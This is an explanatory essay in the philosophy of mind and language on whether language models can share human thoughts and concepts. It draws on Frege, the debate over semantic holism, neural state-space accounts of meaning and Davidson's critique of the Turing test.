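# Whether artificial minds can think as we do and share our thoughts

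## What "thinking as we do" can mean

Whether artificial minds can think as people do, and have the same thoughts, is a question in the philosophy of mind and language. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes held that no machine could arrange words into a sensible answer to whatever someone said to it, something even the dullest person can do. The mathematician Alan Turing took up the question in 1950, when the first electronic computers were running. Since about 2020, the debate has centred on language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and now converse fluently on almost any topic. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces part of the present dispute to words such as "reasoning" and "understanding", which different authors use in different ways. The phrase "thinking as we do" is at least as loose. It helps to distinguish first between a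 thought, which is what someone thinks (for example, that the ice is thin), and thinking, the process of moving from one thought to another.

### One frozen lake, four claims

A fisherman drills several holes in a lake in early winter and finds two inches of new, clear ice. He knows that the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources' *General ice thickness guidelines* tell people to stay off such ice when it is less than four inches thick, so he concludes that the ice is too thin to walk on. A child on the shore, who saw a dog fall through similar ice last winter, reaches the same conclusion as soon as she sees the lake. Someone types the fisherman's measurements into a language model and asks whether the ice will hold. The model outputs "The ice is too thin to walk on." Part of the dispute is whether the model has concluded anything in doing so.

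Someone who holds that all three think alike could mean any of four things:

1. They have the same thought.
2. They use the same concepts.
3. They reach the thought by the same kind of process.
4. They are the same kind of subject, with a body, aims and experience.

Claim 1 concerns content, which is what a thought, sentence or inner state is about and how it represents that thing. The fisherman's belief that the ice is too thin is about the ice, and its content, on the scheme in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, is the proposition that the ice is too thin. People can have different attitudes to the same content: the fisherman believes that the ice is too thin, the child may fear it, and a rival may hope for it. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes and write their general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P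 the proposition. Different words can also express the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" as sentences that express a single proposition. A shared thought therefore doesn't require the model's sentence to match the fisherman's word for word, and such a match isn't enough for a shared thought without some account of what the model's words mean.

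Concepts are components of thoughts. The thought that ice floats and the thought that ice is slippery share the concept of ice. Two people can think about the same thing through different concepts. The standard example is George Orwell, whose real name was Eric Blair. A reader who thinks that Orwell wrote well and a schoolfriend who thinks that Blair wrote well attribute the same quality to the same man. Yet either could learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair, while nobody could learn anything from being told that Orwell is Orwell. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), uses this difference to test whether concepts are distinct. Concepts C and D are distinct if and only if there are two complete contents that differ at most in that one has C where the other has D, and one is potentially informative while the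 other is not.

The reader and the schoolfriend have the same thought if thoughts are the same whenever they ascribe the same property to the same thing. In that case, claim 1 holds without claim 2. But Gottlob Frege held that thoughts differ whenever the concepts in them differ. If he was right, the reader and the schoolfriend have different thoughts, and nobody can share a thought without sharing its concepts.

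The definition of a concept also matters, because different theories make different evidence about a machine relevant. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations, so on their view one would look for a model's concept of ice inside the model. Other philosophers treat a concept as an ability. Having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. By that standard, the child has only part of the fisherman's concept of thin ice, and a model that takes in only text may be good at the inferences but unable to sort ice by its look. A third view identifies concepts with abstract meanings that thinkers "grasp". Its critics object that grasping is an unexplained metaphor, which makes the view hard to apply to machines.

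Arithmetic shows that people can share a thought and its concepts but reach it by different processes. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, a psychology paper, describes several ways to find 5 + 7: recall the answer, break the sum into easier ones (5 + 5 = 10, 10 + 2 = 12), or count on seven from five. All of them end in the thought that 5 + 7 = 12. In the *Give or Take* (2025) experiment, participants reported solving about 63% of additions by recall, 24% by counting and 10% by transforming the problem. These self-reports may not give the exact shares, but they make it doubtful that any single process is "how we think". The lake example shows the same thing. The fisherman infers his conclusion from a measurement and a rule that support it. The child's step may be an association, a move from one thought to another made only because the two have occurred together.

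Two very different subjects can also follow the same process. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained digital computers by comparing them with a human computer, a clerk who calculates by following fixed rules from a book and has unlimited paper. The machine has a store in place of the book and paper, an executive unit that carries out the individual operations, and a control that makes the instructions run in the right order. Given the same instructions, the clerk and the machine multiply two numbers in the same steps, though only the clerk has a body and desires. Their processes match at the level of the instructions, and the clerk's brain need not resemble the machine's circuits. Turing thought this was the level that mattered. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a general calculating machine was entirely mechanical, so Turing considered the use of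 electricity in both brains and computers a superficial similarity and recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

It is less clear that the kind of subject makes no difference to the thought. The thin ice example comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it to make roughly the opposite point. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that believing the ice is dangerously thin means telling oneself and others so without hesitation, objecting when someone denies it and drawing consequences from it. It also means skating warily, shuddering, dwelling on possible disasters and warning other skaters. In Ryle's phrase, these things "hang together on a common propositional hook". A model that only exchanges text can produce the assertions, the objections and the consequences, but it does not skate. Whether it has most of the belief or only a fragment depends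 on how much the wary skating matters to having the belief.

There is good reason to set aside experience, the felt side of the shudder, because the first three claims do not obviously depend on it. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, and an adult is conscious of only a few of their many beliefs at any moment. Millière and Buckner also treat consciousness as a separate question, and they report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. But the philosopher Declan Smithies argues that to believe something is to feel conviction or be disposed to feel it, and anyone who agrees has to address the debate about machine consciousness first.

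### Mental states as roles

Much of the case for machine thought draws on functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on its role in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. That role consists of the state's usual causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, a particular kind of nerve activity may fill this role. On this account, if something made of silicon fills it in a Martian, the Martian is in pain too.

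Functionalism developed in opposition to two rival theories. The identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. This seems to imply that a creature with a brain unlike ours cannot share our beliefs, however similar its behaviour and organisation. Behaviourism, in its philosophical form, equates statements about the mind with statements about how someone is disposed to behave. But no belief leads to any particular behaviour by itself. A man who believes that it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet. Functionalists therefore define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states.

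That looks circular, since beliefs then help to define desires and desires help to define beliefs. In 1972 David Lewis developed a technique of Frank Ramsey's that avoids the problem. One writes out the theory's claims about what causes what, replaces every mental term with a variable, and asserts that some set of states fits the pattern. In a toy version for the lake, there are states x, y and z such that thin ice before the eyes tends to cause x, x and y together tend to cause z, and z tends to cause staying ashore. Here x stands for the belief, y for the wish to keep dry and z for the intention, and no mental word remains. A serious version would need far more clauses, since a theory this small would also fit an automatic gate with an ice sensor.

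For belief, functionalists often mention four causal links:

- Thinking over premises from which something plainly follows tends to cause belief in it, as when the fisherman combines his measurement with the four-inch rule.
- Attending to something in good conditions tends to cause true beliefs about how it looks.
- A belief about what an action would bring about, joined to a desire for that result, tends to cause an intention to act.
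- In conditions that favour sincerity, a belief tends to cause its own assertion.

A language model that handles only text has something that could count as the links with premises and with assertion. It has at best weak substitutes for the links with perception and action, unless engineers connect it to cameras, tools or a robot.

Philosophers disagree about how much a system's internal workings matter if its outward behaviour is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown make-up who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, with all the reactions one would expect. Those who identify belief with patterns of actual and possible behaviour will say that Rudolfo believes what other tax lawyers believe. Those who think belief requires the right kind of internal representation will want to know what is in his head. Functionalism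 is compatible with either answer. It also doesn't specify how similar two roles must be to count as the same, and a very strict standard would separate the child from the fisherman as well as the model from both.

### How a language model produces a sentence

Whether anything in a language model plays a belief-like role depends on how the model works. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer.

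Suppose the input is "The ice on the lake is two inches thick, so it is too". The program first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. To begin with, the list for a token is generic and ignores the rest of the sentence. The layers then revise it. Their central operation, attention, updates the list for each token by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance in context, so that information from "ice" can reach the list for "it". Several attention "heads" do this in parallel at every layer, and each can specialise in a different relation, such as the agreement of verbs with their subjects. The numbers that a layer produces for an input are its activations. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far:

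P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1))

In this case "thin" should score high. The program selects a likely token, appends it and feeds the longer text back in, and it repeats this until the answer is complete.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting the next token. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. If asked whether two inches of ice is safe, it might continue with more questions, as though completing a quiz. Posttraining turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of requests with suitable responses, then use human rankings of its outputs to make helpful, honest and harmless outputs more likely. In a further stage, developers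 train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, told WBUR's *Brainwaves* that people do predict words, but that much more goes on in their brains, which makes human thinking very different from what the models do. She may well be right about the difference, but the training objective alone does not establish it. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining rewards next-token prediction. The inference overlooks posttraining, which rewards other things, and it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of the system. By the same reasoning, people would only ever reproduce, because natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring. Researchers have to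 examine trained models to find out what happens between the input and the word "thin".

### Thinking at all, and thinking as people do

Turing saw that a machine might think without thinking as we do. He had proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator must use typed questions alone to tell a machine from a human being. He then raised what he called a very strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He replied only that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. A machine that played badly would show that it does not talk like a person, but it might still think.

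The word "thinking" also makes the general question unclear. Mitchell points out that it is not really a scientific term and that its meaning has shifted, often in response to AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, many researchers took thinking to be a series of logical steps and tried to program those steps into computers, with little success on real-world problems. Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The four claims about the lake are somewhat clearer, because we can say what would count for or against each.

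Something can also have the same content as a thought without thinking at all. A sign on the shore with the words "Thin ice" carries a true message about the lake, but no one supposes that the sign thinks. Likewise, the model's sentence could have the same content as the fisherman's belief even if the model doesn't think. The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models do not think. Gottlieb and colleagues reject their argument but do not conclude that the models think like people. They suspect that a language model, if it thinks at all, moves between thoughts only by association. On that view, the model at the lake could think without ever inferring anything. The child may have reached her conclusion by association this time, but she is also able to infer.

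## Whether two minds can have the same thought

The fisherman and the child at the lake reached their conclusion in different ways, but it is natural to say that they now think the same thing. In a 1918 essay, Gottlob Frege asked what a thought must be if two people can ever share one. He contrasted thoughts with ideas, his word for whatever belongs to one person's consciousness, such as impressions, images and moods. Two people who look at the same green field each have an impression of green that belongs only to them, and nobody can compare the two impressions.

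If thoughts were ideas in this sense, each student would have a private Pythagorean theorem. Two students could neither agree nor disagree about whether the theorem was true, because each would mean a different one. Frege compared them to two people who argue over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. But people do contradict each other, and many mathematicians work on the same theorem. Frege concluded that a thought has no owner and that different people can grasp the same one.

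The same reasoning applies to machines. If a language model outputs "The ice will hold" and the fisherman objects, his objection conflicts with the output only if the output has content that he can reject.

Frege's argument shows that people must be able to share thoughts, but not that any particular pair of speakers does, and Frege admitted that some do not. In his example, Leo Peter knows Dr Gustav Lauben as the only doctor living in a certain house, while Herbert Garner knows only Lauben's date and place of birth. Both use the name for the same man, but they attach different senses to it. A name's sense is the way it presents its bearer, so the same sentence about Lauben expresses one thought for Peter and another for Garner. Frege wanted a strict science to give each name a single sense. For everyday talk, Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*,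 credit him with the less strict view that two speakers rarely share exactly the same sense for a name but can communicate if their senses are similar.

### The argument from holism

Peter and Garner differ because each happens to know different things about Lauben. If all concepts work like that, the problem spreads well beyond names. The view that they do is semantic holism. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, define it as the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of every other, so that what someone means in thinking of a dog depends on what they mean in thinking of a lightbulb. The argument from holism to the conclusion that nobody shares a thought goes as follows:

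1. Some of a thinker's beliefs help to make one of their concepts the concept of ice.
2. No principled line separates those beliefs from the rest of what the thinker believes.
3. Therefore all of the thinker's beliefs help to make it the concept it is, and a difference in any of them makes a different concept.
4. No two thinkers have all the same beliefs.
5. Therefore no two thinkers have the same concept of ice.
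6. Thoughts differ whenever the concepts in them differ.
7. Therefore no two thinkers have the same thought about ice, or about anything else.

Some beliefs plausibly matter to whether a person has a concept. If a man thought that ice was hot, alive and made of wool, we would doubt that he had the concept of ice. The claim that no line separates these beliefs from the others comes from W. V. Quine. In 1951 he argued that nobody has a satisfactory way to tell analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, such as "Bachelors are unmarried", from synthetic statements, which are true because of how the world is. Thinkers also clearly differ in their beliefs. The fisherman knows the four-inch rule and the child doesn't, and the child remembers a dog that the fisherman never saw.

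The step from some beliefs to all of them is weaker. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. And even if a concept depends on every belief, not every difference in belief has to produce a different concept. A class's average mark depends on every pupil's mark, yet two classes with different marks can have the same average. A holist could say that concepts are like averages, but would then have to explain which differences in belief cancel out or don't matter, and that is close to the line-drawing that Quine thought nobody could do.

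The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that holism would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible. For example, "People who believe that the ice is too thin stay off it" would be a generalisation about at most one person, since nobody else could have that belief. It might not even cover that person for long, because learning anything new would change the belief. The fisherman and a rival who thinks two inches is plenty would no more disagree than Frege's two men with their banknotes. However, the argument from holism gives no special reason to doubt that machines share our thoughts, because a model would fail to share the fisherman's thought for the same reason that the child does.

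### Three ways out

Fodor denies that beliefs help to make a concept what it is. On his view, the concept of a dog is about dogs because dogs are causally connected to it, whatever the thinker believes about them. Paul Churchland's *Neurosemantics* (2007), which rejects this view, describes Fodor's basic concepts as independent atoms, each tied to some aspect of the world by its own causal link. The fisherman and the child can easily share such a concept. Churchland objects that they can share it too easily, which leaves it a minor mystery why people ever misunderstand each other. Fodor's view also has trouble with George Orwell, because the concepts of Orwell and of Blair link to the same man and so the link can't distinguish them. Fodor located the difference in the mental symbols that carry the content. This allows two symbols for one man, but content alone then doesn't explain why "Orwell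 is Blair" is news.

Other philosophers say that only some inferences matter. To have the concept of a bachelor, one might have to infer that bachelors are unmarried, but not hold any particular belief about their kitchens. Two thinkers who made the same core inferences would share the concept. This reply relies on the distinction that Quine attacked, and the core is hard to find even for ordinary concepts. A small child, for example, can think that the ice is slippery before learning that ice is frozen water. In 1962 Hilary Putnam imagined finding out that all cats had been robots controlled from Mars. He thought we would say that cats had turned out not to be animals, rather than that there had never been any cats. If he was right, even "Cats are animals" isn't part of the core.

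A more popular reply is that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. Frege seems to have thought so about names, and Cappelen and Dever list several later theorists of communication who say it more generally. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that similarity cannot do what philosophers want a theory of meaning to do. A theory of meaning should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but the sentence is false of a man in a coma. A theory of meaning should also help to explain what people do. Fodor and Lepore observe that a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very like one without, and that tigers rely on this resemblance to catch their prey.

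They also point out that similarity does not carry over from words to sentences as sameness does. If "brown" means the same in "brown dog" and "brown cat", we can work out both phrases from their parts. But things are always similar in some respect, and the respect can change from one comparison to the next. A cat resembles the leopard in "the leopard is on the mat" because both are felines, and a leopard resembles the explosion in "the explosion caused a lot of damage" because both are dangerous, yet nothing in the second sentence resembles a cat.

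These examples are a serious problem for any view that does without sameness altogether. They are less of a problem for a mixed view, on which two people's words refer to exactly the same things but their ways of conceiving those things are only similar. On that view, "Nixon is dead" has the same truth condition for both speakers, however differently they conceive of death. In 1892 Frege tolerated differences in the sense of a name as long as it referred to the same thing. But the mixed view needs something other than similarity to determine what each person's words refer to.

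### Concepts as positions in a space

All of this assumes that we know what it means for two concepts to be similar. Churchland tried to define this similarity using neural networks. A layer with three units produces three numbers for each input, which specify a point in a three-dimensional space. In his simplified example, a face-recognition network places faces that look alike close together in such a space, though a realistic space for faces would probably need at least twenty dimensions. After training, the points for different people or families form distinct regions, and Churchland identifies concepts with these regions or with the typical points in them.

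Churchland holds that a point gets its content from its position among the other points. In *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, he compares it to a dot on a road map. The dot stands for a particular crossroads because of its distances from everything else on the map, not because of anything about the dot itself. Its grid reference doesn't determine what it stands for either, because the map would be just as good if the printer had turned the road system by 45 degrees on the sheet. Churchland is happy to call this holism. He thinks that people's concepts do differ, and that it is a minor marvel that anyone understands anyone.

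Fodor and Lepore's main objection is that positions can be compared only within one space, and different thinkers have different spaces. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension, closeness to Guadalajara, that the second person's lacks. Positions don't help us decide whether their concepts of Nebraska are still similar, or how many such differences would make them dissimilar, because nobody has said how to compare positions in spaces with different dimensions. So the old problem of deciding which beliefs matter to a concept remains, now as the problem of deciding which dimensions matter.

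Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist, proposed to ignore the dimensions and compare only the distances between points. A small invented case shows how this works. Network A has two units in its middle layer and network B has three. Each receives pictures of a dog, a wolf and a car, and their middle layers produce these numbers:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
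| Network A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Network B | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 4) | (1, 5, 1) |

The two rows have little in common, and one cannot even subtract a point in A from a point in B. But within each network, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. In both networks, the distance from dog to wolf is 3 and the distance from dog to car is 4. The distance from wolf to car is √(3² + 4²) = 5 in A and √(0² + 4² + 3²) = 5 in B. So in both networks the dog and the wolf are the closest pair, the wolf and the car are the farthest apart, and the distances are in the same proportions.

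Laakso and Cottrell express the agreement as a correlation between the two lists of distances, which here is 1, the highest possible. Moving, rotating, reflecting or enlarging the whole arrangement of points doesn't change the correlation. Churchland's own measure does depend on size. He divides the difference between each pair of matching distances by their sum, then subtracts the average of these fractions from 1. If all of B's distances doubled to 6, 8 and 10, each fraction would be one third, and his measure would fall from 1 to about 0.67 while the correlation stayed at 1.

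### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted colours. They had instrument readings of the light from 627 samples of red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and they trained small networks to name the colour. To imitate species with different senses, they gave the readings to the networks in four codes:

- In the "real" code, each sample was a list of 12 decimal numbers.
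- In the binary code, the same 12 readings became 96 ones and zeros.
- In the Gaussian code, a pattern of activity over five units stood for each reading.
- In the sequential code, the network received only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so the number still carried some information about it.

For each code they trained five networks, each with three units in the middle layer and different random starting weights. They then recorded the middle layer's activations for each of the 627 samples and calculated the distance between every pair of samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network. The correlations between the distances in networks with the same code were all above 0.87. The correlations between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes were above 0.8, and those between any of these and the sequential networks were somewhat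 lower.

The figure of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the codes were already alike. Before any training, the distances between samples in the real code had a correlation of nearly 1 with those in the Gaussian code, and the distances in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the others, so it gives the best test of whether networks with different senses come to agree.

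In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the middle layer from one unit to ten, using only the sequential code and a fuller version of the real one. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, size made little difference. Within each code, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934. The networks had not simply copied their inputs, since the correlation between the middle layers and the input codes averaged only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one. But the correlation between networks with different codes was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. They may be right, but the low correlation leaves their claim about different "sensory organs" with much less support than their claim about different numbers of units. They published a journal article on the work in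 2000.

The experiment answers one challenge by showing that two networks with different numbers of units can arrange the samples in nearly the same way, and that the similarity can be measured. It is less clear that this answers the holism argument, which starts from differences in belief. All of these networks had learned to sort the same samples into the same five categories. In that respect they were more alike than any two people are, so their agreement is little evidence about thinkers who classify things differently.

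In a related criticism, Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of confusing two kinds of dimension. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, or units in a network, and a position in it represents how active each one is. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness or closeness to Guadalajara. Laakso and Cottrell compared networks with different numbers of units, whereas Fodor and Lepore had asked about minds with different beliefs. Fodor and Lepore add that similar neural states need not have similar effects. A pattern of activity that makes a small animal flee might not do so if the same neurons were part of a larger brain. Churchland replies that his measure picks out an abstract pattern, not neurons as such. Two brains could share this pattern even if they differed in every connection, and a machine could share it with a brain.

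Fodor and Lepore's example of rocks helps to show how much of their criticism remains. One person locates the concept of a rock by hardness, colour and weight. Another adds a fourth dimension, animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. It would be odd to call their concepts similar just because they match on the three shared dimensions. The example is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion of fitting the smaller space inside the larger one. It is a weaker objection to comparing distances, if the comparison includes enough other things. Someone who thinks rocks are animate will put them closer to living things than the rest of us do, which will lower the correlation. The measure can therefore detect a difference in belief, but it doesn't determine how low the correlation can go before two people no longer have similar concepts, which is what Fodor and Lepore asked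 about Nebraska.

### The same triangle for different things

Now suppose that a third network, C, places the apple at (0, 0), the pear at (3, 0) and the hammer at (0, 4). The apple is 3 from the pear and 4 from the hammer, and the pear is 5 from the hammer. These points form the same triangle as network A's points for the dog, the wolf and the car, because in each network two items are similar and the third is different. Yet the point that represents the apple in C corresponds to the one that represents the dog in A, so matching distances do not settle what the points represent.

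Laakso and Cottrell did not face this problem because they knew which sample had caused each point. They matched the point for a red sample in one network with the point for the same sample in another before comparing distances. In 1998 Churchland also held that a point's causal relations to the world are part of what gives it content. The philosopher Evan Tiffany complained that labeling the points by their outside causes looked like cheating, since the theory was supposed to find similarity of meaning inside the network.

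Churchland accepted the complaint and dropped the labels in *Neurosemantics*. To compare two unlabelled solids, he lines up their longest edges and rotates one solid until the corners coincide, trying mirror images as well. Real arrangements are almost never symmetrical, so two with the same shape can normally be matched in only one way. Churchland counts the corners that coincide as identical in meaning. When no perfect fit exists, he takes the best one and calls the meanings similar.

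The longest edge in triangle A runs from wolf to car, and the longest in C runs from pear to hammer. When this procedure lines them up, the only perfect fit awkwardly pairs wolf with pear, car with hammer and dog with apple. A defender of Churchland can reasonably reply that three points are far too few. A person has many thousands of concepts, and it would be an extraordinary accident if one person's concepts of animals and vehicles had exactly the shape of another's concepts of fruit and tools, with everything else fitting too. So a close match between two large arrangements can be good evidence that they concern the same things. But a map of one island would still be a map of that island even if it happened to fit another perfectly. Similarly, a match can be evidence that two concepts have the same content without being what gives them that content.

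Churchland could also accept the result. He says his procedure finds roughly what other philosophers call narrow content, the part of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. The dog point and the apple point might have the same narrow content. But they could not contribute to the same thought in Frege's sense, because Frege took thoughts to be what is true or false, and it is true that dogs have four legs but false that apples do.

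The difficulty persists in larger networks. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that matching structure in two models' inner states does not by itself show what either model represents. Comparisons of such structure are now common in neuroscience and AI, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that they can also mislead researchers about the underlying mechanisms.

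The obvious remedy is to restore the causal links that Churchland dropped, so that A's point is about dogs because dogs cause it. Fodor and Lepore ask what positions in a space would then add. If a link with red things is enough to make one of the dimensions stand for redness, a link with dogs should be enough to make a concept stand for dogs. One possible answer comes from the concepts of Orwell and Blair, which link to the same man. In the mind of someone who hasn't heard that Orwell was Blair's pen name, one may lie close to the concepts of novels and essays and the other close to memories of school. The link with the man can settle whom both concepts are about, while their positions explain why this person would learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair.

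## Whether a machine's words mean what ours mean

If a concept is about dogs because of its links with dogs, it is unclear whether a language model can have such a concept. The model learns from text about dogs and, unless engineers add cameras or a body, never encounters a dog. The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised a similar difficulty for Turing's test, in which a judge puts typed questions to hidden players. In "Turing's Test" (1990, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), he argued that the judge could not find out whether a machine thinks, though he did not argue that machines cannot think.

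### Davidson's case against the test

Davidson agreed with Turing that what a thinker is made of does not matter in principle. He wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people are made of and still regard his friend as a person. But he thought the contest with a human player was a distraction. In Turing's version the machine competes with a woman, and Davidson pointed out that even a pebble that never answered would get some score, since a judge might take it for an especially uncooperative woman. He therefore imagined a single object behind a screen and a judge who has to decide whether it thinks.

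Normally we can tell that someone thinks, without knowing what they think, by seeing that they are human. In Turing's test, the judge can't see the object being tested and has only its messages to go on. Those messages are evidence of thought only if the object means something by them, and Davidson held that the judge can tell that it does only by working out what it means.

Suppose the answers are in good English, suit the questions and show knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must lie behind the answers, but the judge still doesn't know whose thought it is. Someone might be typing the replies. The organisers could rule this out by truthfully telling the judge that the object works alone. But a programmer who understood English might have given the object only rules for producing some words in response to others. The answers would then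 have a meaning, as a recorded station announcement does, but the object would mean nothing by them.

To tell whether a machine's words mean what ours mean, a judge has to know how those words connect with things in the world. With people, we usually take the connection for granted because we assume they learned their language in the ordinary way. If we don't know the language and have no translator, we have to work out what the words mean by watching the speakers, which philosophers call radical interpretation. An interpreter might notice that a woman agrees to a sentence whenever a dog runs past and rejects it at other times, and guess that the sentence means that a dog is there.

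An interpreter who guesses what a speaker's sentence means has to assume that she is mostly right about what is in front of her and mostly consistent. Otherwise she might believe that dogs are goats, and the interpreter would have no reason to prefer one interpretation to another. Davidson calls this assumption the principle of charity, though he insists that it has nothing to do with kindness.

Davidson held that interpreting someone's words requires a speaker, an interpreter and a world that affects them both. He called this triangulation. Turing's judge can see the machine's words but not, for example, a dog they seem to describe, and so cannot see whether the dog had any effect on them. Critics often object that the test considers only outward behaviour, but Davidson objected that it shows the judge too little of that behaviour.

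He concluded that the object's body matters after all. It must respond to many of the same features of the world as the judge does, and the judge must be able to see it respond. He admitted that it is unclear how much like a person the object has to be. Great differences in size, mobility or what it can perceive would limit communication and thought, but blind people perceive the same things as sighted people, and a creature can show emotion in many ways. He thought it made most sense to treat the ability to think as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

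Davidson argues that even watching a machine deal correctly with dogs would not give a judge enough evidence that it means what we mean by "dog". He imagines a man who has never seen or heard of dogs but has lived among "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When the man meets his first dog, he says "That's a dog", just as we would. But he is mistaken, because he learned the word from cogs and it refers to cogs when he uses it. Only his past makes his meaning different from ours, since he now behaves just as we do.

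Now suppose that engineers fit a computer with a sensor and a program that make it output "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Somebody's knowledge of dogs must have played a part in this, but it may have been the engineers' knowledge. If the computer has never encountered a dog, Davidson says, it can't mean dog by the word, and we have no reason to think it means anything. A machine could think, on his view, if it resembled people in the important ways, had a suitable history and was open to interpretation by a human being. (The last condition goes with his view that a conceptual scheme nobody could translate makes no sense.)

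### Which steps hold up

This argument dates from 1990 and assumes that a programmer wrote the rule that takes the machine from "two inches" to "too thin". A language model learns that rule in training, without anyone writing it. But Davidson's question about whose thought lies behind the answers still applies. The model learned from text written by people who had stood on frozen lakes, and perhaps all the meaning in its output is theirs.

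Another of Davidson's demands is now easier to meet. In a companion essay, he says that a computer would need a great many beliefs to have even one. A computer that reports that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin on Tuesdays does not know this, he argues, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day. Davidson allowed that engineers could in principle add the missing information, and a current language model can supply all of it and much more about Turin. Whether this amounts to belief is still in dispute.

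The demand for a history is harder to assess, because Davidson draws two conclusions from it. The case of the cogs supports the conclusion that a speaker's past can affect which things a word refers to, but not, by itself, the conclusion that a speaker with no such past means nothing at all, since the man among the cogs did mean something.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, argues that a machine without causal contact with the world would lack certain concepts, but that this is no reason to say it lacks intelligence. In his view, nobody can think about Plato or water without some causal connection to them, but to have the concept of a leg, one only has to know what legs do for a creature. If you discovered that you had always been a brain in a vat, fed with false experiences, you might conclude that you had never thought about Plato, but you would hardly conclude that you had no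 idea what a leg was. Your grasp of arithmetic would be as good as ever.

A defender of Davidson can ask how the brain in the vat knows what legs do. An explanation of legs mentions walking, weight and the ground, each of which needs explaining in turn, and perhaps the explanations must end in contact with something. Kuczynski doubts this. He adds that if it is true, we should stop defining intelligence as skill with propositions, since a disembodied duplicate of Einstein would plainly not be stupid. His examples are less persuasive because they are all brains. We readily suppose that a brain has dreams and experiences, but it is much less clear that a language model does.

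Even if Kuczynski is right, the model at the lake could share only some of our thoughts. It could share the thought that seven is a prime number, and perhaps the idea of something too thin to bear a person's weight. But ice is frozen water, and he says nobody can think about water without a causal connection to it.

Davidson supplied the hardest case for his demand. He imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, seems to remember his life, greets his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts or feelings because it had never met the friends, or a dog, or anything else, not because its origin was strange.

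This is plausible for memory, since nobody can remember a party they did not attend, but much less plausible for everything else Swampman might seem to think. Its brain would be indistinguishable from Davidson's on any examination, and it could give the rest of his lectures. A functionalist who cares about how states would interact from now on will say it has had beliefs from the start. Others accept part of Davidson's verdict. Landau and Keren report that the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks content depends on a system's history, grants that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. On such a view the lack is temporary, because Swampman starts to acquire a history as soon as it interacts with anything.

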